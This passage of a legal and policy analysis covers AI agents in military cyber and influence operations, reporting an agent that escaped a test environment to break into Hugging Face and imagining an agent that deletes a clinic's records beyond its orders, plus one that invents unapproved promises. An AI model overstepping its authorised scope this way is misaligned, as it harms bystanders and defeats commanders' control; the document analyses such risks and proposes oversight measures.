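| Also any disabling of a system | Yes | Yes | No |
| Also the loss or corruption of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but non-binding study of cyber law, records unanimous agreement among its international experts only on the first test. Most of them also accepted the second, and Ukraine has recently endorsed both. The test in the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* is whether the effects would count as a use of force if someone had caused them by physical means. Emily Bobenrieth, a US Army lawyer, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025) that using AI does not change the classification under any of these tests, because it depends on the consequences.

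NotPetya shows how much the choice of test matters. Maersk lost hundreds of millions of dollars, but it could restore most of its machines by reinstalling their software, so under the first two tests its losses might not count as damage from an attack.

The last row depends on whether data count as an "object", the legal term for property that attackers may not target unless it has military value. Most of the Tallinn experts thought data do not count, because an object has to be tangible, and Israel agrees. France holds that civilian data such as bank and medical records are protected. The most common kind of mistake an agent could make is deleting the wrong records, which takes one command. Under the narrower view, nobody has a legal duty to verify beforehand that those records are a military objective.

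States have reasons not to settle which cyber operations count as attacks. Jeff Biller, a professor of cyber law at the US Air Force Academy, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that they value being able to disrupt civilian services without clearly carrying out an attack. He expects lawyers to approve whole categories of AI capability after testing instead of reviewing single operations, because they can't assess actions that take milliseconds. This would work only if the test networks resembled the ones the agent later enters, and a force often doesn't know what those look like until the agent is inside.

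Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also requires states to review new weapons for legality. No state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon, according to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026). The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. That policy doesn't treat every cyber capability as a weapon, so an agent that officials class as a general tool for network access might escape review. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons wouldn't cover such an agent either, because it excludes cyber capabilities.

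The ICRC is developing a digital emblem, equivalent to a red cross on a hospital roof, to mark the computers of protected medical services. Military users tried it in an exercise in 2025. An agent could check for the emblem before acting, without revealing itself. The emblem would cover only medical services entitled to display it, so an agent could not treat every unmarked system as a legitimate target.

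### Rules below that threshold

Most state hacking happens outside armed conflict or falls short of an attack, and three other rules may then apply. Governments disagree most about one of them, sovereignty. France maintains that penetrating its systems, or producing effects on its territory by digital means, can breach its sovereignty. Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that sovereignty is a general principle that does not imply a specific ban on cyber operations. The Pentagon's top lawyer took a similar position in 2020, finding too little consistent state practice to establish such a ban.

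States do agree that international law prohibits coercive intervention in matters another state may decide for itself, such as its elections or foreign policy. The International Court of Justice stated this rule in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. Disabling a country's tax system to force it out of an alliance would probably break the rule, but spying alone would not. On the British view, the campaign that Anthropic described therefore broke no specific rule of international law, but on the French view it may have breached the sovereignty of every country where it entered computer systems.

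Due diligence concerns the countries an operation passes through. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. Some governments, including Germany, consider this binding in cyberspace. Others accept it only as a voluntary standard, which is how UN experts worded it in 2015. Either way, the duty depends on what the government knows, and an AI agent that passes through a country's servers in an afternoon may be gone before the government learns of it.

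### American authorisation and reporting

Two sets of rules govern who may approve an American military cyber operation and who must be told about it. Section 394 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, lets the defence secretary conduct operations, including secret ones, when "appropriately authorized". It classes secret operations as a traditional military activity, which exempts them from the stricter process for covert action. The secretary must brief the defence committees in Congress every quarter.

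President Trump's 2018 National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13) governs the approvals. It is classified, but CyberScoop reported in 2022 that it allowed the Pentagon to authorise operations without White House approval and that the Biden administration was reviewing it. *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay, 2026) reports that the current administration also plans to update it. Because of the secrecy, outsiders may not learn whether a new version sets any rules for AI agents.

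Section 395 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires written notice to the committees within 48 hours after a "sensitive" operation. A sensitive operation targets a terrorist group or a country with which the United States is not in publicly acknowledged hostilities. It must also cause side effects or carry a medium or high risk of side effects, intelligence loss, political retaliation or unwanted detection. The secretary can choose to report an operation that does not meet this second condition. Section 396 requires notice within 48 hours when the military uses an approved cyber capability as a weapon, and quarterly summaries of legal reviews. Both sections exempt covert action.

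PolicyRisk's *Notification Requirements for Sensitive Military Cyber Operations*, updated in April 2026, has the same text for section 395 but leaves out any changes made by Public Law 119-60, the defence act of December 2025.

Under these texts, Congress learns of operations after they happen, and the Pentagon doesn't have to say whether an agent ran them or at which points people gave approval. The 48-hour period for notifying Congress starts when the operation ends, and that end is hard to identify if an agent stays in a network for months. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) identifies a wider version of this gap, in which a state is internationally responsible for what its cyber command's systems do, but international law doesn't require it to give its legislature the record of who authorised them.

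The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (August 2026) is more explicit about approval, though it concerns private companies. It sets up a programme that lets firms act, under federal control, against foreign criminal groups. A firm needs the government's express written approval before it carries out an operation that causes effects, according to *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley. If the firm uses an AI agent, one approval could still cover thousands of the agent's steps.

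### An agent that exceeds its orders

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the agent had been working on a cybersecurity benchmark. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, rejected the idea that it had gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." The agent pursued the goal its developers had set, using means that went far beyond what they had intended.

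A military agent could fail in the same way. Suppose that during a publicly acknowledged war, a commander orders an agent to make an enemy missile unit's supply records unusable. The agent deletes them, then finds a backup with a commercial hosting company in a neutral country. The commander did not mention backups. The agent deletes that copy too, along with the patient records of a clinic that uses the same server.

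No rule clearly covers the second deletion, although the clinic lost its records. Whether it was an attack depends on the disputed tests. The server still works and no part needs replacing, so the deletion is clearly an attack only on the view that protects data, unless the commander should have expected it to harm patients. The neutral country could complain of a breach of sovereignty, which France would recognise and Britain probably would not. The ban on intervention doesn't apply because the agent's state did not try to coerce the neutral country, and that country's government did not know enough to have a duty of due diligence.

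The state is still responsible if the agent exceeds its orders, because a state answers for its armed forces even when they exceed theirs. The commander's position is less clear. According to Bobenrieth, a panel of lawyers concluded that commanders must watch for signs that an AI system is behaving in unintended ways and judge in real time whether its use is still lawful. A commander would find that duty hard to meet if the first sign came after the deletion.

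Under American reporting rules, Congress might not learn of the accident for some time. Section 395 covers operations *intended* to affect a country outside acknowledged hostilities, and nobody intended to affect the neutral country. Section 396 would apply only if officials had approved the agent as a weapon. If they had not, Congress might first hear of the accident at the next quarterly briefing, and only if somebody in the command had noticed it.

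Technical limits would protect the clinic better than any of these rules. The force could give the agent credentials that work only on the enemy's network, and use separate equipment to block all other connections. It could also let the agent read files but require a person's approval for every deletion. The commander would then have received a request to erase data on a foreign company's server, and could have taken twenty minutes to find out who else used the server.

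## AI in influence operations

In a cyber operation, a commander can require an AI agent to get approval before it deletes a file. The right point for a person to step in is less obvious in an influence operation, because it works through thousands of posts or conversations, most of them harmless on their own.

### Three levels of review

Suppose the force whose port is under missile fire wants the enemy's missile crews to desert. It sets up a language model to chat with soldiers and their relatives on messaging apps under invented names. A person could review the campaign's aim, its templates and audiences, or each message.

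| Level | What the reviewer approves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Encouraging crews to desert | Staff choose arguments that stir up hatred of a minority |
| Templates and audiences | Messages about unpaid wages and safe surrender, for soldiers and their families | The model makes a promise that nobody approved |
| Each message | A reply telling one soldier's mother which road is safe | The reviewer doesn't know that the road is mined |

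An officer who approves a leaflet has read every word of it. When an AI model converses with the audience, it writes each reply in response to the person's last message, so most of the text does not exist when the officer approves the template for the conversation.

Experiments give an idea of how much text a human reviewer would have to read. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI replies averaged 294 words, and a typical conversation had about six of them. Reading one conversation at 240 words a minute would take more than seven minutes. If the model held 10,000 conversations a day, twenty people working a combined 240 hours could read about a fifth of one day's conversations. Each conversation also contained about 37 factual claims, so at two minutes per claim, the same staff could check fewer than 200 conversations.

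The force could have a second model screen the replies. Suppose the first model sends 60,000 replies a day, one in 1,000 contains a dangerous promise, and the second model stops 95 percent of those. Three dangerous promises would still reach people every day. As with strikes, checking a random sample would show how often this happens but could not undo the promises already sent.

### What persuasion experiments found

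Language models could already write persuasive propaganda several years ago. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues showed Americans articles by foreign propagandists or by GPT-3, a model from 2020. About 24 percent of people who read no article agreed with the propagandists' claims, compared with about 47 percent of those who read the human propaganda and 44 percent of those who read GPT-3's.

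Conversation works better than a fixed text. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, then chatted with one of 19 language models, which had instructions to persuade them, and gave their ratings again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation, and tested what made the models more persuasive:

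| Change | Added effect in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message from it | 3.60 |
| For open models, software that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies | 2.32 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |

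Personal data therefore added little, although the conversations adapted to each person anyway because the model answered what that person wrote.

The most persuasive models tended to be less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used another AI model to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81 percent as accurate. They had first compared its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. When they told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. They estimate that an AI with the most persuasive combination of features would shift opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. It would make about 22 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and six or seven of them would be inaccurate (29.7 percent) instead of about one (16 percent).

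The false claims do not seem to be what makes the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, its claims became slightly less accurate, but it was no more persuasive. Persuasion rose with the total number of claims, and models that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong. A force could therefore probably require accuracy without losing much persuasive power.

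It could not rely on its audience to report errors, though. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

Those later experiments compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. The AI models shifted opinion 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, four of whom were world champions, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. After the debaters had practised against the AI, it still led them by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace, with replies of about 55 words that arrived after 92 seconds.

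This matters for message review because an officer would need more than a minute just to read a 294-word reply before releasing it. But the experiment made replies slower and shorter at the same time, and Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's persuasive advantage mainly to the number of claims it could fit in. Long replies that arrive late might therefore persuade almost as well. If so, having an officer approve every message would limit how many people the force could talk to more than how well it persuaded them.

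### From a trial to a real audience

Participants in these trials had agreed to take part and were paid, but few soldiers will spend a quarter of an hour debating with a stranger online. The AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months later.

Suppose a campaign contacts a million people and 1 percent of them stay for a full conversation. If those 10,000 people shift by 12.9 points, the average shift across the million is 0.13 points, falling to 0.02 several months later. A small average shift can still matter if an election is close or if the 10,000 include the missile crews. But the campaign's staff would struggle to detect a shift this small. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, a survey comparing people inside and outside the audience would need more than 800,000 people in each group to have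 an 80 percent chance of detecting a 0.13-point shift.

Harm is also hard to trace. A false post about a vaccine may contribute to a death months later, but the person who died may also have heard doubts from neighbours, newspapers and politicians. Commanders may therefore never learn how much harm a campaign did or whether it worked.

Getting people to see the content has often been harder than producing it. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said in 2024 that AI helped propagandists produce and translate more material but did not solve the problem of distribution, according to Michigan Public. CyberScoop quotes Meta's analysts as saying that the fake news sites of Doppelganger, a persistent Russian operation, did not "get much amplification by authentic audiences" on Meta's platforms.

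### Campaigns linked to Russia, Iran and China

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened when the propaganda outlet DCWeekly adopted AI. DCWeekly was part of a Russian-backed network that the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed in December 2023. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, the study compared nearly 23,000 articles from before and after the outlet adopted AI and found that output had doubled. In a survey experiment, the later articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones.

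The study compared a single site over time, so more money or staff might explain part of the increase. It measured how much the site published and how survey participants reacted, but not how many ordinary readers saw the articles and believed them.

Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company founded by a research institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, describe more ambitious plans. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that the 399 pages describe a product called the GoPro Intelligent Propaganda System. According to Defense One (2025), the researchers who found the documents say GoLaxy has run campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan, though nobody has publicly confirmed that the government controls the company.

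The same researchers wrote in an essay carried by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that the files include profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. GoLaxy said it had not collected data targeting American officials. The small effect of personal information in the British experiments suggests that such profiles may add little to persuasion, but they could still help an operator decide whom to approach. The documents are better evidence of what GoLaxy offers than of what its campaigns have achieved.

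On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind one Russian and one Iranian operation. The Russian operators ran a front organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, through an invented person named Mia Clark. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre hired local people, who apparently did not know who they were working for, and that much of what it published was their own research. The operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents.

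In most cases, though, OpenAI did not see the Russian operators using its models to write campaign material. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that they mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. The superior's view of the campaign therefore came from reports that were a poor substitute for independent feedback, because the operators had an interest in describing it as a success and ChatGPT helped them write fluently.

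Some of the claims did spread. OpenAI placed the Russian operation in category 5 of its six-category scale for how far a campaign spreads, the highest rating it has given. Category 5 means that prominent people have repeated the content. The scale does not measure how many people changed their minds.

The Iranian operators used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI investigated the two operations' claims of success and concluded that stories placed in established media seemed to have reached more people than fake social media accounts did. This fits Nimmo's earlier point about distribution, because an outlet that accepts an article provides an audience that a fake account lacks.

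Well-disguised campaigns can also fail to find an audience. In August 2026 OpenAI described another Russian campaign, built around a website with copied academic work and an index of "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. It appears to have reached relatively few people.

A single message is often not enough to identify an influence operation. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network from China that campaigned against new data centres in the United States. Many Americans also oppose these centres, so a post could be accurate and express a common opinion while deceiving readers only about who wrote it.

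The companies that supply the models can act as an outside check. In February 2026 OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). But operators can switch to a model they run themselves. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues added software that selected the most persuasive replies from a small open model. The model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which matched or exceeded that of a much larger OpenAI model from August 2024.

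### The US military's campaigns

Democracies run covert campaigns as well. TimesLIVE's *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, describes how the US military tried to turn people in the Philippines against Chinese medical aid. From spring 2020, soldiers and contractors in Florida used fake accounts posing as Filipinos to attack Chinese masks, test kits and later the Sinovac vaccine. Reuters identified at least 300 of these accounts on X. In Central Asia and the Middle East, the military spread the claim that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin and might therefore be forbidden to Muslims.

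There is no sign that AI wrote these posts. The case matters because people made the decisions at every level, and the campaign went ahead even though at least six senior State Department officials objected. In the past, an embassy's opposition might have stopped it, but in 2019 Mark Esper, then defence secretary, signed a secret order that let commanders bypass diplomats in operations against China and Russia. A senior officer involved told Reuters, "We weren't looking at this from a public health perspective." Reading each post more carefully would have changed little, because the posts served the aim that commanders had approved.

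Stopping the campaign took about a year. Facebook warned the Pentagon in the summer of 2020, and the Pentagon promised to stop spreading such material about Covid-19 but did not. Facebook complained to the Biden administration early in 2021. The National Security Council ordered an end to the anti-vaccine messages that spring, but some appeared through April and other deceptive posts continued into the summer.

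Nobody knows how many people the campaign harmed. In June 2021 only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, against a target of 70 million. However, a controversy over a dengue vaccine had already made many Filipinos suspicious. Reuters could not establish how many people saw the posts or whether the posts put anyone off vaccination.

The Pentagon began an internal review in late 2021 and expanded it in 2022, after Stanford University researchers reported some of the fake accounts. The review found that military leaders had not kept enough control over their contractors, and uncovered other messages that an official described as "many, many leagues away" from any acceptable military objective. The Pentagon then withdrew parts of Esper's order, required commanders to work closely with American diplomats in the target country, and restricted messages aimed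 at whole populations. The vaccine campaign went wrong in the approval of its aim and audience, and these changes affect who gives that approval.

More recent plans could make it harder for people to review messages. *Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025) describes a list of technology that US Special Operations Command hopes to buy within five to seven years. The list includes AI agents with specialised roles that would "increase the scale of influence operations". According to the list, online discussion moves too fast for military personnel to keep up, and software could help to "control narratives and influence audiences in real time". A spokesman said the Pentagon's rules for responsible AI require human oversight and decision-making. In the statement Biddle quotes, he did not say whether a person would approve messages or only plans.

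Companies already sell AI tools for influence operations. A sponsored article in Breaking Defense (2026) advertises Sentr, an AI "command center" from the contractor Two Six that identifies propaganda and drafts responses. Staff could review the drafts if they can read them as fast as Sentr produces them.

### When planted content returns as intelligence

False messages can also mislead the force that sends them. Suppose the influence unit in the port example posts 60 complaints a day in the names of enemy soldiers, saying that the missile crews have no food or fuel. An intelligence team in the same force uses AI to search social media for signs of low morale, as developers working for Ukraine have done. The team normally finds 20 genuine complaints a day. It now finds 80, and its own side wrote three quarters of them. The software reports a collapse in morale, and a commander who relies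 on that report may attack too early.

The same content can return through intermediaries. A local news site may repeat the complaints, an ally may pass on the story as its own reporting, and a language model may include both in a summary. An analyst looking for a second source would then find several, all originating with the influence unit.

Propaganda could mislead the governments that produced it well before AI. In 1981 the journalist Claire Sterling published *The Terror Network*, which blamed the Soviet Union for much of the world's terrorism and impressed William Casey, then the director of the CIA. Melvin Goodman, who worked on Soviet affairs at the agency, later said that its analysts had recognised some of her evidence as propaganda the CIA had planted in European newspapers. There appears to be no public example of a military force misleading its own AI tools with its propaganda,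 although secrecy would make one hard to find.

Tests show that planted material can get into chatbots' answers, but the measured rates differ. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about false claims from a pro-Russian network called Pravda. They repeated the claims a third of the time. An academic test published later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found this in only about 5 percent of answers, mainly on subjects that reliable sources had hardly covered, which would include the morale of a single missile unit.

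An influence unit could give analysts a list of its accounts and messages so that their software could filter them out. But armed forces tell very few people about covert operations, and Reuters notes that exposure can damage alliances. One compromise would be an automatic check that flags items for analysts to disregard without explaining why. This would catch copied text but miss a rumour that a soldier's mother heard from the model and repeated in her own words. A model that writes a different reply for every person produces many such rumours.

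A US special operations leader has warned that AI-enabled deception could endanger operations and make a large war more likely (Tucker, 2026, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*). If leaders stop trusting digital information altogether, they may dismiss a genuine report, including one that would have stopped a wrongful strike.

### Which deceptions the law allows

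The law of armed conflict permits many kinds of deception. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I lists misinformation as a lawful ruse, along with camouflage and decoys. It prohibits perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing enemies by leading them to believe that the law protects them, or requires them to protect someone else, and then betraying that belief. For example, falsely telling enemy missile crews that their general has fled is a ruse, but promising them safety if they surrender, in order to shoot them when they arrive, is perfidy.

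Suppose the model invents that promise by itself, and another unit, unaware of it, shells the crossroads and kills the crews. This is probably not perfidy, because nobody intended a betrayal. The force could reduce the risk by requiring a person to approve any message that mentions surrender or names a place before it is sent. Few conversations should need this approval, so a small staff might manage the work.

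The protocol also bans threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. A truthful warning to leave a district before an attack is lawful and may save lives, but a false threat to destroy the district, made only to cause panic, could break this rule. The two messages might be worded almost identically, so a reviewer has to know the campaign's purpose and whether an attack is planned.

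States must not encourage others to violate the law of war. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had done so by giving the contra rebels a manual on psychological operations that advised "neutralizing" selected judges and officials. The court could read the manual, but if a model gave similar advice to one militia member in a private chat, the only evidence might be in the logs of the force operating the model.

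In peacetime, an influence operation counts as unlawful intervention in another state's affairs only if it is coercive, so the main question is whether deception can amount to coercion. On a narrow view it can't, because people who believe a lie still make their own choice. On a broader view it can, because a lie can take away a state's control over its own decisions, for example by giving voters the wrong election date. New Zealand's government took a broad view in December 2020, when it said that a prolonged, coordinated disinformation operation could break the rule against intervention if it significantly undermined a state's public health efforts in a pandemic. The American campaign against Chinese vaccines was running at the time. Nobody has measured how much it undermined vaccination, so it is unclear whether it crossed New Zealand's threshold.

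Human rights law protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information across borders, and it bears most directly on attempts to silence people. The special operations document refers to suppressing "dissenting arguments", and getting critics' accounts removed would interfere with their expression more plainly than arguing with them would. It is less clear that a state violates people's freedom of expression by lying to them. In a 2017 joint declaration, experts from the UN and regional organisations called on states not to spread statements they know to be false, but the declaration isn't binding. The United States also maintains that its main treaty obligations on this subject do not apply outside its territory.

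American law sets a firmer limit at home, where Section 2241a of Title 10 bars the Pentagon from spending money on propaganda unless Congress has specifically authorised it. Reuters found no evidence that the vaccine campaign targeted Americans. But people in California can see a post written for readers in Manila, and an AI system that responds to anyone who replies may be unable to determine which country the person is in. Avoiding Americans would require checks on each conversation as well as approval of the intended audience.

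Congress has given the Pentagon more freedom abroad. In 2019 it explicitly authorised secret influence operations, even outside areas of active hostilities, and it requires quarterly briefings on them. Under Section 398 of Title 10, the military must also notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours after it starts a new plan for such operations or changes a plan's scope. The notice must describe the plan's objectives, intended audience and methods. Legislators could therefore learn that a plan was aimed at soldiers' families without learning what messages an AI model had sent to any of them.

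## The law of armed conflict and responsibility for AI-supported attacks

The law of armed conflict restricts attacks on an enemy much more than it restricts deception. Its rules on attacks predate modern AI, and they apply in the same way whether an analyst or a program proposed the target. Most of them appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977.

| Rule | Articles | What an attacker must do |
|---|---|---|
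| Distinction | 48, 51(2), 52(1)–(2) | Attack only fighters and military objectives, meaning objects that contribute to military action and whose destruction offers a definite advantage at the time |
| Doubt | 50(1), 52(3) | Presume that a person is a civilian, and that a house or school is not in military use, if this is in doubt |
| Ban on indiscriminate attacks | 51(4) | Aim each attack at a specific military objective, with a weapon that can hit it and whose effects can be limited |
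| Proportionality | 51(5)(b), 57(2) | Refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage |
| Constant care | 57(1) | Take care to spare civilians throughout every military operation |
| Feasible precautions | 57(2) | Do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that limit harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian |

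The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, and Iran signed but never ratified it. In the 2026 war these rules therefore applied only as customary law, which arises from what states do out of a sense of legal duty and binds them without a treaty. Just Security notes that the definition of a military objective and the duty to take precautions are widely accepted as custom.

The United States resisted the rule on doubt for longer. Until 2023 the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary international law required any presumption of civilian status. It now tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This presumption protects a farmer's lorry much less once a database or a model has labelled it as military, because the label is itself information indicating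 a military objective. A weak or outdated label can remove the protection unless somebody checks how good the information is.

Many states define "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military circumstances. An officer who has twenty minutes and a second sensor to check the supposed launcher on the farm road has to use them. If the launcher seems about to fire, further checks may not be practicable.

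Armed forces sometimes create the time pressure that makes checking impracticable. Article 57 binds those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it. Lack of time is therefore a weak excuse for a headquarters that schedules 1,000 strikes for one day with only enough staff to review 480 properly, unless the enemy forced that pace.

Proportionality requires officers to weigh the expected civilian harm against the expected military advantage for each attack. A standing permission to endanger up to 20 civilians, such as the Israeli order of October 2023, limits the harm but doesn't show that it is proportionate. Twenty civilian deaths might be lawful in a strike that stops a major attack but plainly excessive in a strike on one junior fighter. The comparison also does little to reveal a misidentified target. If officers mistake a school for an empty military building, they will expect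 almost no civilian harm and judge the strike proportionate.

### What a reasonable commander may rely on

Courts judge commanders by the information they had at the time. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic destroyed much of northern Norway because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him on other charges but acquitted him over the destruction, because he could honestly have thought it justified by the danger as it appeared to him.

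Later courts added a more objective standard. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo. To judge proportionality, the tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Under this standard, a commander's honest belief is not enough if the commander failed to use good information that was available.

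A commander can reasonably rely on something nobody can explain. A dog handler can't say how the dog recognises explosives but can report how often it has been right. The equivalent evidence for a model's score is how often the model was right in tests on similar targets in similar conditions. A commander who sees "launcher, 0.95" without knowing those results can't tell whether one such label in twenty is wrong or one in three, because a score of 0.95 doesn't necessarily mean that 95% of such labels are right.

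A well-tested score does not replace a check that somebody could make. Suppose a commander knows that 5 percent of the software's vehicle labels are wrong, and the video behind one label takes two minutes to watch. The video might show whether that particular label is wrong, which the general error rate cannot do. Relying on an unexplained score alone is therefore reasonable only if the software has done well in relevant tests and no further check is practicable. An explanation is still useful, because an officer who learns that the label was based on long tubes in the image knows what to look for.

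The law sets no percentage of certainty that a commander must reach. Britain's military manual gives a person the benefit of the doubt only if "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the available information. Given the same 95 percent certainty, two careful officers could disagree about whether the remaining 5 percent is substantial doubt.

The opposite problem arises when a commander ignores software that works better than people. The protocol doesn't oblige a commander to attack a lawful target, so rejecting a recommendation to strike breaks none of these rules, however accurate the software is. Failing to use the software to find civilians is harder to defend. Suppose analysts miss 10 of every 100 civilian buildings on a target list, while software misses 4 and takes a minute to run. A commander who has the software and doesn't run it has failed to take a feasible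 precaution.

Lawyers have debated a similar question about guided bombs. Most accept that the law doesn't require a state to buy them, but a commander who has both guided and unguided bombs must consider which would spare more civilians. By the same reasoning, a force that never acquired the software would not break the rule by working without it. Having the better tool doesn't justify dismissing the analysts either, because if their mistakes are unrelated to the software's, the two together would miss, on average, fewer than one of the 100 buildings.

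### Whether decision support needs a legal review

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether the requirement covers software that only advises.

The case against requiring legal review of decision-support software is that the software does not itself do the damage. A 2009 manual on air and missile warfare, which experts prepared under a Harvard programme, defines means of warfare as weapons, weapon systems and platforms used for attack. A program that displays a ranked list is none of these. If everything that informed a targeting decision counted as a means of warfare, states would have to review maps, radios and spreadsheets too. The decision to fire also remains subject to all the rules in the table,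 so skipping the review would not make an unlawful attack lawful.

However, the wording "means or method" suggests that the drafters meant to cover more than weapons. The legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska has argued that legal reviews should extend to AI decision support. Software that proposes targets for hundreds of strikes may affect what bombs hit far more than a new fuse, which would get a review. Routinely attacking from a software-ranked list after a check of a few seconds could also count as a method of warfare, whatever the status of the program itself.

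The argument for review gets stronger as the software does more. It is weak for a shared map but strong for a system that proposes a target and, after one approval, completes the link from sensor to weapon, because that software is hard to separate from the weapon system it directs.

A review would rarely end in a ban, since commanders could use almost any such program lawfully in some situation. Its value would be in setting conditions of use, which would require reviewers to examine settings and data as well as code. Lowering a cut-off score can add thousands of civilians to a target list without any change to the code, and the wrong label in Minab was in a database. A legal opinion would also soon be out of date if developers revised the software every 90 days, as they did with early versions of the Maven Smart System.

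Somebody has to test the software whether or not Article 36 applies, because under Article 57 a commander can't reasonably rely on an untested tool. Article 36, if it applies, requires the state to do this before any unit receives the software. Otherwise, a commander in the middle of a war may be the first to ask for test results.

### The state, the commander and the individual

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whatever tools they use, and can't pass that responsibility to a contractor or a program. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, which restates a rule from a 1907 Hague convention, makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of its forces and liable to pay compensation for violations. Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz’s Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* applies the rule to the Iran war and states that if American forces break the law of armed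 conflict, the United States has committed an internationally wrongful act.

A state can face a claim even if no individual is found guilty. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. The settlement ended a case Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice, which can hear such claims only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

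Commanders are responsible for their own orders and, in some circumstances, for crimes by their subordinates. Under Article 86 of the protocol, superiors are responsible if they knew of a breach, or had information that should have revealed it, and did not take feasible steps to prevent or punish it. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), applies a "should have known" standard to military commanders. It holds civilian superiors responsible only if they knew of the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to it. Just Security doubted that command responsibility would apply to the Minab strike, but it used the civilian standard for military commanders.

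Even the stricter standard has a large gap, because it makes commanders liable only for other people's crimes, and software can't commit a crime. If the analyst and the officer below the commander both made honest mistakes, there was no crime for the commander to prevent. Prosecutors would have to show that the commander's own decision was criminal.

An individual commits a war crime only with the required state of mind. Rona (2026) points out in *The Iranian School Strike* that not every violation of the rules of armed conflict is a war crime. Corn (2024) explains in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability* that war crimes in attacks are almost always defined by the attacker's conduct, so a terrible result doesn't prove a crime. The Rome Statute covers "intentionally directing" attacks at civilians or civilian objects, and its general rule requires intent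 and knowledge. The Yugoslavia tribunal required less in Galić's case, holding that an attacker who recklessly accepts a known risk of hitting civilians can also be guilty, but that negligence isn't enough.

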